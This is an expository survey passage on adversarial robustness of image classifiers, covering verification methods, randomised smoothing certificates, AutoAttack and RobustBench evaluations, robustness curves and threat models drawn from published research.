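*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists Lipschitz estimation by extreme value theory among methods with statistical guarantees, meaning that their claims have a stated error tolerance. This classification is generous for CLEVER, because any such tolerance assumes that the fitted distribution also describes unsampled gradients.

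### Relaxing the network

Other verifiers use a simpler, larger set of outputs that is guaranteed to include every output the network can produce under the perturbations being checked. If this set contains no misclassification, none of those perturbations causes one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. Researchers call these verifiers incomplete, while a complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time.

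One relaxation of the mixed-integer program lets each variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 3, the linear program allows any output from 0 to 0.75 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. These errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

The choice of relaxation affects the certified radius. Suppose a margin equals 0.12 − |δ|, and a network computes |δ| as ReLU(δ) + ReLU(−δ). The true minimum perturbation size is 0.12. For |δ| ≤ ε, each unit's output can reach ε. A verifier that tracks only these ranges adds them to get 2ε, so it certifies a radius of 0.06. The linear relaxation bounds the outputs above by (ε + δ)/2 and (ε − δ)/2. These bounds sum to ε, so in this example it certifies the full 0.12.

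On real networks, the linear bounds of the time were much looser. For small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best ℓ∞ radius incomplete verifiers could certify was on average less than half the true targeted minimum, and the gap grew with depth.

Branch and bound combines relaxation with exact search. When the relaxed problem is inconclusive, the verifier splits a unit into its on and off cases and computes tighter bounds for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, uses this method. It passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics card, tightens them by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent, and adds each split as a further constraint.

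### Certificates for a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which outputs the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every input value. The method doesn't examine the inside of the network.

Suppose f predicts class A with probability p under this noise, where p is above one half. Moving the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs. The worst case for A is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where the probability of A falls to

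Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. While this probability stays above one half, g still outputs A. No ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can therefore change g's output. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

In practice, p is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. If f predicts A for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.56. The number of samples also limits the radius: at the same confidence level, it is only 1.23 even if all 1,000 copies agree, and 1.9 if 100,000 copies agree.

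The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, but the original classifier f may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01. The guarantee therefore helps only if users deploy g, which requires running f many times per prediction. Increasing the noise level σ enlarges the certified radius for a given p, but heavier noise usually makes f less accurate and lowers p.

### The reach of verification in 2026

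Exact verification has improved considerably on the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

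Proofs are harder for image classifiers. The competition report also gives results for six convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. The last column gives the range in which robust accuracy must lie, from the proven share to the proven share plus the timeouts, assuming the verifier found an error for every other image.

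| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
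| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At 8/255, the range is narrow, but these networks classify only 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with the 95.3% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with normal training. At 2/255, the wide network has fewer images proven robust, but it might still be the more robust of the two because verification timed out on so many of its images.

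Verifiers can also handle larger networks. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. Vibecheck settled 89% on a TinyImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters. The two vision transformers in the competition's CIFAR-10 benchmark were much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters each, and the perturbation budget was only 1/255. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its questions allow changes to only a single pixel, so parameter counts alone don't show what verifiers can handle.

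Proving that no adversarial example exists takes more work than finding one. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a deliberately simple tool that ran PGD and then basic linear bounds found 33 adversarial examples, the same number as α,β-CROWN. But it produced no proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 127. The benchmark's designers had removed images that basic bounds could already certify, so the contrast is sharper than it would be on a random sample.

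A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. One benchmark contained adversarial examples hidden so that ordinary attacks would miss them. On its 60 questions, the organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one incorrect or unsupported answer and NeuralSAT, another verifier, for eight. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues report that the verdict on a counterexample close to the decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Minimal perturbations end on that boundary, so even a proven minimum may be off by a rounding error when the network is run.

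## Measuring a model by its minimal perturbations

The size of a minimal perturbation measures how robust a classifier is at a single input. To measure the classifier's overall robustness, researchers combine the sizes for many inputs, usually a set of test images.

### The robustness–perturbation curve

An input stays correctly classified under every change of size at most ε exactly when its minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of inputs whose minimal perturbation exceeds ε:

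ρ(ε) = (inputs with a minimal perturbation larger than ε) / (all inputs)

Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve. Inputs that the model already misclassifies have a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. It never rises, because a larger ε only adds to the perturbations an attacker can use.

Suppose models A and B classify the same five images correctly. The minimal perturbations have sizes 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for A, and 0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for B.

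| ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 1.35 | 0% | 20% |

The curves cross, so which model is better depends on ε. B scores 60% whether tested at ε = 0.5 or ε = 1, while A falls from 80% to 0%.

The area under a curve equals the mean size of the minimal perturbations, which is 0.5 for A and 0.92 for B. The median is the point where the curve drops below 50%, which is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. Both averages are higher for B, and neither shows that A leads between 0.4 and 0.6.

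The curves of real networks cross too. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered images (95.3% versus 90.8%) but less accurate under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1 (51.4% versus 86.3%).

### PGD, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most studies report only one point on the curve, the robust accuracy at a standard ε. The defence paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical. It gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable test.

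AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: APGD with cross-entropy loss, APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, FAB, and Square Attack. The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it.

AutoAttack needs fewer passes through the network when the model is easy to fool. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used fewer than 200 forward and backward passes on models with 0% robust accuracy, and 7,566 on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy.

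RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, measured mainly with AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in four categories.

| Data and budget | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
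| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ was a large network called MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts another network with the same architecture first, perhaps because it used an older version of the leaderboard.

These gains come with lower accuracy on unperturbed images, which robust accuracy doesn't measure. Bunzel found that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 99.5% accuracy, 5.9 percentage points more than MeanSparse. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture. On average, CIFAR-10 models robust under ℓ∞ were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

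A fixed budget has practical advantages. Everyone tests the same ε with the same attacks, so results from different papers are comparable. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defence's developers can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that researchers have tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models. If an application has a known limit on the attacker's changes, robust accuracy at that limit is also the relevant measure.

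RobustBench aims to list the best-known robust accuracy for each model, so it can replace AutoAttack's figure with the result of an adaptive attack, which researchers design for a particular defence. AutoAttack can flag models whose robustness it may have overestimated.

### How a weak attack overstates robustness

If an image's smallest adversarial perturbation has size 0.6 but the attack finds only one of size 0.9, the image wrongly counts as robust at every ε between the two. Each such error raises part of the measured curve above the true one.

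If this happened for two of model A's images, the measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.7 would be 40%, although the true figure is zero. A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two models if it works worse on one than on the other. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB shows how large the error can be.

Saving computation can have a similar effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its robust accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. Leaving out an attack can only raise robust accuracy, though testing fewer images can shift it either way.

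### Scoring attacks by the best result for each image

If an attack finds a distance of 0.5, that might be the true minimum or twice the minimum, and the attack's output doesn't show which. Cinà and colleagues therefore compared attacks in AttackBench. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. These smallest distances form a curve at or below that of every individual attack.

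A fair comparison of attacks requires giving each the same amount of computation. Equal iteration counts don't ensure this, because some attacks use two passes through the network per iteration, while others add restarts or search for their own settings. Cinà and colleagues placed each model inside a program that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack at the limit. The program also saves the closest adversarial example found, because many implementations return only the last one.

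They then scored each attack by the area under its curve. Let ε₀ be the point where the curve of best distances reaches zero. The score, called optimality, is

(ρ(0) × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area for the best distances)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The score runs from 0%, for an attack that finds nothing within ε₀, to 100%.

Suppose model B's five distances are the smallest that any attack found, so ε₀ is 1.4 and the area is 0.92. If an attack finds 0.5 instead of 0.3 for the first image and matches the other four distances, its area is 0.96. The attack's score is (1.4 − 0.96)/(1.4 − 0.92), or about 92%.

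The score depends heavily on the most robust image. If the fifth image had a best distance of 14 instead of 1.4, the same mistake on the first image would give a score of 99.6%. A score close to 100% can therefore hide large errors on the easier images.

Cinà and colleagues averaged the scores over several models, so that an attack designed for one model wouldn't automatically come first. Only a few attacks outperformed all the others. The researchers also found large differences between implementations of the same attack, and five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing. Results in papers that introduce new attacks are therefore weak evidence of progress, especially when those papers use different models and amounts of computation.

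The benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) measures how close each attack comes to the smallest perturbation that any attack found, although the paper describes it as measuring closeness to the smallest possible perturbation. If every attack misses a smaller perturbation, the best attack still scores 100%.

### Combining attacks to estimate the whole curve

The most effective attack may differ from image to image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built suites of minimum-norm attacks and, for each image, kept the smallest perturbation each suite found. They could then estimate the whole curve without choosing an ε in advance.

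They used 30 models trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks and decide how to split the budget among them, then tested the suites on the other 13. Each larger suite extends the one before it, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue to 8,000 or 12,000 if the result isn't clear.

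AutoAttack gives one point on the curve per run, so for comparison Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows for how many of the 13 test models the new suites did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the average change in measured robust accuracy at the standard ε. A negative number means the suite found more errors than AutoAttack.

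| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 passes | Standard ε, 12,000 passes | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | +0.2 points |

The largest improvement was under ℓ2. For one ImageNet model at ε = 3, AutoAttack measured 20.3% robust accuracy and the 12,000-pass suite measured 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by at least 4.8 percentage points.

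Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its standard ε and used at most 6,691 passes on the test models. Of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, 166 are in ℓ∞ categories, so the new suites don't improve the most common leaderboard test. For their budget, however, they estimate the whole curve, while AutoAttack gives one point. They also cover ℓ0, which AutoAttack does not. The 12,000-pass ℓ0 suite scored 98.1% to 99.8% optimality on the test models.

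Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the 17 models used to build the suites and the 13 used to test them. This suggests the suites work on new models, but the two groups weren't fully independent, because seven of the 13 test models came from teams that also had models for the same dataset among the 17.

The optimality scores also depend on the pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues took the best distances, which they call the attack frontier, from their own pool. AutoAttack wasn't in it, so a suite lost no points for missing a closer example that only AutoAttack found. Scionis and colleagues also included only white-box attacks that use gradients, and they acknowledge that this pool can't fairly test defences that obscure gradients. Like any single attack, the frontier gives only upper bounds on the minimal distances.

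This affects one of Scionis and colleagues' suggestions for saving computation. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established model with 12,000 passes and a new one with 4,000, and the new model's curve is already lower everywhere. More attacks on the new model can only lower its curve further, so they say the evaluator can reject it. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new model's curve. The shortcut is reasonable for choosing between models under a fixed test, but it doesn't prove which one is more robust.

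### Rankings that depend on ε and the norm

To see how much the choice of ε matters, Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models shifted at least two. Some of these shifts may reflect tiny differences, since three of the ImageNet models were within one point of each other at the standard ε. The researchers found only one pair of models whose order under ℓ∞ reversed beyond the standard ε.

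They proposed ranking models by the Defense Optimality Index, which uses the area under the whole curve. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model achieved. The index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the curve of these largest distances. For models A and B, the largest distances are 0.3, 0.6, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.96, so A scores 0.5/0.96, or 52%, and B scores 0.92/0.96, or 96%.

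Ranking models by the index instead of by robust accuracy can change which one comes first. One CIFAR-10 model had 66.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, behind two models with 67.8%, but it had the highest index, at 87.7% compared with their 83.8% and 83.7%.

The index gives equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance, which avoids having to choose one. A model can therefore improve its score by resisting changes large enough to alter what the picture shows, even if it fails more often under small ones. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust, and recommend looking at the range that matters for the application.

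The choice of norm can matter even more than the choice of ε. The table shows how five CIFAR-10 models ranked among the 20 on the index with 12,000 passes.

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the first four models came first under the norm used in its training. The model that led under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under every other norm, so a model's rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is little evidence of how well it resists attacks that change only a few pixels. The model trained against three norms still ranked only 15th under ℓ∞.

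### What the nearest point leaves out

The robustness–perturbation curve uses only the distance to the nearest misclassified point. It doesn't show whether the decision boundary is close in one direction or in many. An attacker who can find the minimum needs only one direction, but more directions may help an attacker who has to search with few queries.

Paiton and colleagues measured this on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused any misclassification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it. They continued until they had 50 directions, all at right angles to each other.

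A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions. The first perturbation would point straight at one flat boundary, so any direction at right angles to it would run parallel to that boundary and never reach it. Each further direction would rule out at least one more of the nine boundaries. The networks can have 50 such directions only because their boundaries curve.

The table shows accuracy when the attacker can change the image only along a given direction.

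| Network | Largest ℓ2 change | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

On the ordinary network, a change of 0.25 along the tenth direction still caused an error on 89% of the images. Distances grew fastest over the first few directions. The changes became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only after the 50th for the ordinary one.

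Paiton and colleagues also tested random combinations of these directions. The boundary was usually close to the image in the combined directions too, which suggests that adversarial examples fill continuous regions around an image and aren't isolated points. However, the researchers left out combinations that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. These were as much as 60% of the samples for the ordinary network, so the average distances describe only part of each region.

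Fifty directions are also few compared with the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. The projection of random noise onto a 50-dimensional subspace typically has only about an eighth of the noise's length (√(50/3,072)). A network can therefore have many adversarial directions and still classify images correctly under random noise much larger than its minimal perturbations.

The slow growth was much less clear on MNIST. An ordinary network's accuracy was 1.8% after a change of length 2 along the first direction, but 83.5% after a change of the same length along the fifth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. These figures suggest that the number of nearby directions depends strongly on the data, although Paiton and colleagues describe the MNIST results as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10.

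Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the image and flattened it. It usually also increased the number of different wrong classes near an image, which can't be seen from the nearest boundary point alone.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (2026), Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measure how much decision boundary lies near the data. In one version, they choose random points around the training images and use FGSM to test whether the predicted label can change within a small distance ε. The share of points where the label can change corresponds to one minus the height of the robustness–perturbation curve at ε, except that it is computed on random points instead of test images and counts changes in prediction instead of errors.

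For small ε, this share is roughly proportional to the area of the boundary, because the points within ε of the boundary form a layer 2ε thick. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), convolutional networks with less boundary area were generally more accurate. The relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks.

FGSM misses some adversarial examples, so the measured share is a lower bound. Burfitt and colleagues found that in networks trained for too long, gradients often vanished at points away from the training data. FGSM works poorly there, which could make such a network's boundary look smaller than it is.

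## Threat models, and whether real attackers need the smallest change

Whether the size of a minimal perturbation matters for security depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain their threat model with a self-driving car approaching a stop sign. A camera photographs the sign, software converts the photograph into pixel values, a classifier computes a probability for each type of sign, and the car brakes if the classifier identifies a stop sign. An attacker could paint the sign, tamper with the camera's data or corrupt the photographs used for training.

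### What the attacker wants

The survey lists four goals, in what it treats as increasing order of difficulty:

- Confidence reduction: the classifier still outputs "stop", but with a lower probability.
- Misclassification: the classifier takes the stop sign for any other sign.
- Targeted misclassification: the classifier outputs one chosen class, such as "go", for an image that the attacker is free to choose.
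- Source/target misclassification: the classifier takes this particular stop sign for a "go" sign.

The list goes back to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also credit that paper for the terms "targeted" and "untargeted".

The word "targeted" causes confusion because papers use it in different senses. Most attack papers use it for getting a given input classified as a chosen wrong class, which is source/target misclassification on this list. An attacker who can choose the image has an easier task, since they can pick one that the classifier already almost classifies as "go". *Wild Patterns* uses "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users. It calls an attack error-specific if only one wrong class will do and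 error-generic if any will.

Lowering a classifier's confidence can cause an accident without any misclassification. Suppose a car brakes only if the probability of "stop" is at least 0.6. A change that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.55 leaves the classifier's answer correct, but the car doesn't brake. Misclassification can't occur until the probability falls to 0.5 or less, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is larger than the smallest change that keeps the car from braking.

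### What the attacker knows

In the survey, a white-box attacker knows the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data as well as the model itself. The survey divides black-box attackers into three classes:

- A non-adaptive attacker knows the distribution of the training data but can't query the model. They might photograph road signs and train their own classifier.
- An adaptive attacker can choose inputs and see the answers. They might buy the same car and show it altered signs.
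- A strict black-box attacker can record inputs and answers but can't choose the inputs. They might follow the car and note what it does at each sign.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the adaptive attack to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography and the strict attack to a known-plaintext attack. They describe black-box attackers as mainly trying to train a substitute model, a description that largely excludes attacks that search using only queries, such as HopSkipJump.

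*Wild Patterns* points out that no attacker starts with zero knowledge. For example, if a malware detector runs each program and monitors its behaviour, adding code that never runs will not change the detector's output. The attacker therefore has to know at least what kind of evidence the detector uses.

### What the attacker can change

At test time, the attacker can change only the inputs. During training, according to the survey, an attacker may be able to add data, modify existing data or interfere with the learning algorithm.

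The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The table compares the two for classifiers and other predictive models.

| Part of the threat model | Chakraborty and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Four degrees of wrong output | Disrupting the service, forcing wrong outputs or extracting private information |
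| Attacker knows the whole model | White-box | White-box |
| Attacker has data like the training data | Non-adaptive black-box | Gray-box |
| Attacker can query the model | Adaptive black-box | Black-box |
| Attacker can only watch inputs and outputs | Strict black-box | No separate class |
| Control during training | Adding data, modifying data, corrupting the algorithm | Control of training data, model or source code, with or without control of labels |
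| Control after training | Altering test inputs | Altering test inputs, sending queries |

All four of the survey's goals fall under forcing wrong outputs, which NIST calls an integrity violation. NIST distinguishes between causing any wrong class and causing a particular one only when it describes individual methods. It also uses "adaptive" differently, to describe an attacker who knows about the defences and plans around them.

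Neither list of capabilities includes how large a change the attacker can make. *Wild Patterns* includes it as part of the set of modifications open to the attacker, and recommends testing a classifier as that set grows.

### Where the smallest change fits

The threat model for the minimal untargeted perturbation assumes a white-box attacker who alters inputs at test time. The attacker's goal is misclassification, which is the easiest of the four attacker goals that still produces an error. The attacker may change every pixel and tries only to minimize the size of the change. The model ignores computation, queries, expertise and the difficulty of painting a real sign.

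These generous assumptions make the minimum a lower bound for many weaker attackers. An attacker who starts from the same photograph can't cause an error with a smaller change, no matter what they know, which class they want or what they have to leave unchanged.

The bound doesn't apply to attackers who start from a different input or don't care how large the change is. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most real attackers are like this.

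### Few attackers have to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues examined papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and justified them on security grounds. Nearly all these papers assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε under some norm. To find out which attackers would face this restriction, the researchers described five sets of options an attacker might have and looked for a realistic example of each.

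| What the attacker may submit | Starting input given? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from the original | Yes | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | Yes | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine | No | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | No | Spam or malware |
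| Anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The attackers in the last three rows have no original input x, so there is no perturbation to minimise. The attacker pirating a boxing match does have an original, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen.

The stop sign is the usual example of a threat from small perturbations. An attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. These methods need no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Cars also have to cope with signs that the wind blows down. A fallen sign does not make the classifier wrong, though, since there is no longer a stop sign to recognise. So the car's safety can't depend on the classifier alone, but the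 example doesn't settle how robust the classifier should be.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack may go unnoticed for longer and may be easier to deny, but they object to treating invisibility as a requirement. If no invisible change works, the attacker can make a visible one or choose another input. The size of the change is then one of several things an attacker weighs, and they may accept a larger change to save effort.

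*Adversarial Examples* goes further and considers small and large perturbations equally important for security, because a machine can't tell them apart. This is reasonable when nobody looks at the input, but guards at an entrance would notice a mask. Gilmer and colleagues would expect an attacker there to choose a good disguise, which fools both the guards and the camera, over glasses that fool only the camera.

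They also tested whether robustness to small changes helps against larger ones that keep the content. They attacked the best MNIST defence of the time, a model that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attack altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries and without access to its weights. The defence wasn't designed to resist such changes, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but it does show that a guarantee within a small ℓ∞ distance may offer little protection against an attacker who isn't limited to that distance.

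### Attacking with unaltered inputs

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who submits random images would need about 16 on average to find one that RobustBench's leading ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 misclassifies, and about 200 for the best ordinary model.

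Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. FGSM examples occupy a tiny part of the input space, yet an attacker can find them easily and reliably. He gives more weight to whether an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models than to how much of the input space the errors fill. He recommends choosing a model based on how often attacks are likely to occur.

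This choice can be put as a formula. Suppose a defence loses a percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall if the share of inputs under attack is greater than

a / (a + g)

For the two CIFAR-10 models, a is 5.9. If attacks within the budget always fool the ordinary model, g is 75.3, and the robust model is better once attackers supply more than 7.3% of the inputs. In a similar comparison by Kannan and colleagues, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold was 7.1%. Both figures assume that attackers stay within the tested budget and that every error is equally harmful, but a car that misses one stop sign may do more harm than one that brakes many times without need.

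### Why an attacker might want a confident error

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to two lines of research that began separately. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest changes that altered their output. Biggio's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors. For that purpose, an attacker who can change an input by up to a certain amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

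The one-value classifier used earlier shows the advantage of making more than the smallest change. Its input is 0.30 and its output changes at 0.42. Suppose a camera adds a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction. An attacker who raises the value to just past 0.42 succeeds only about half the time. An attacker who uses a budget of 0.20 to raise it to 0.50 succeeds every time, because the camera never records less than 0.45. Inputs that one model misclassifies with high confidence also transfer better to other models.

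In a test with real images, researchers gave the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, a defence that rejected images whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. It worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones made the features of a laundry detergent bottle indistinguishable from those of the attacker's chosen class, although the picture still looked nothing like that class. Someone who tested only the smallest changes that fooled the undefended classifier would have overrated the defence. Recomputing the minimum with the rejection rule in place would have avoided this mistake.

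*Wild Patterns* also claims that minimal perturbations give guarantees only against an average amount of change, and recommends plotting accuracy against the maximum change instead. The criticism is fair if researchers report only the mean distance. But the recommended plot, the robustness–perturbation curve, depends only on the exact minimum distance for each input, not on the model's confidence in its errors.

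The recommended attacks don't give a guarantee either, since any attack can miss errors. The argument for focusing on confident errors is therefore strong as a description of what attackers want, but weaker as a criticism of measuring the smallest change.

### What attackers do in practice

Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which passes pages to human analysts when its image classifier is uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

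The sample covers only pages the classifier was uncertain about, so it leaves out any that the classifier confidently misclassified. Even so, if many attackers had used minimal perturbations, some should have appeared in the sample, because these perturbations end at the decision boundary, where a classifier is typically least certain.

Attacks on face recognition were also simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or showed deepfakes, photographs or videos of someone else. US prosecutors later said one man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

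Despite these cases, optimised attacks may still be harmful. Researchers have used more sophisticated methods against commercial products, such as training a substitute model to attack an email filter, but NIST lists these as demonstrations. Attackers may also abandon simple methods once those stop working.

An example in *Wild Patterns* shows the danger of relying on the attacks seen so far. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of files. They suspected that the detector's non-linear classifier made it robust. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and gradient-based attacks showed that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

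### When distance and appearance disagree

Even an attacker who has to avoid notice would not necessarily minimise a norm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people barely notice when an image shifts by one pixel, though the shift is a large change under any norm. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph with a vertical edge between black and white, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 672 values by the maximum amount. This change has a Euclidean length of about 26, roughly 80 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed on an ImageNet network. A search for the smallest norm would never return this shift, although an attacker might find it just as useful.

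A smaller change can also alter the true class. Suppose that drawing ten white pixels, a change with a Euclidean length of about 3.2, turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST makes a change of length 7, and people can still read the digit. A limit of 3.2 would therefore rule out the FGSM change but allow the one that makes "7" the correct answer.

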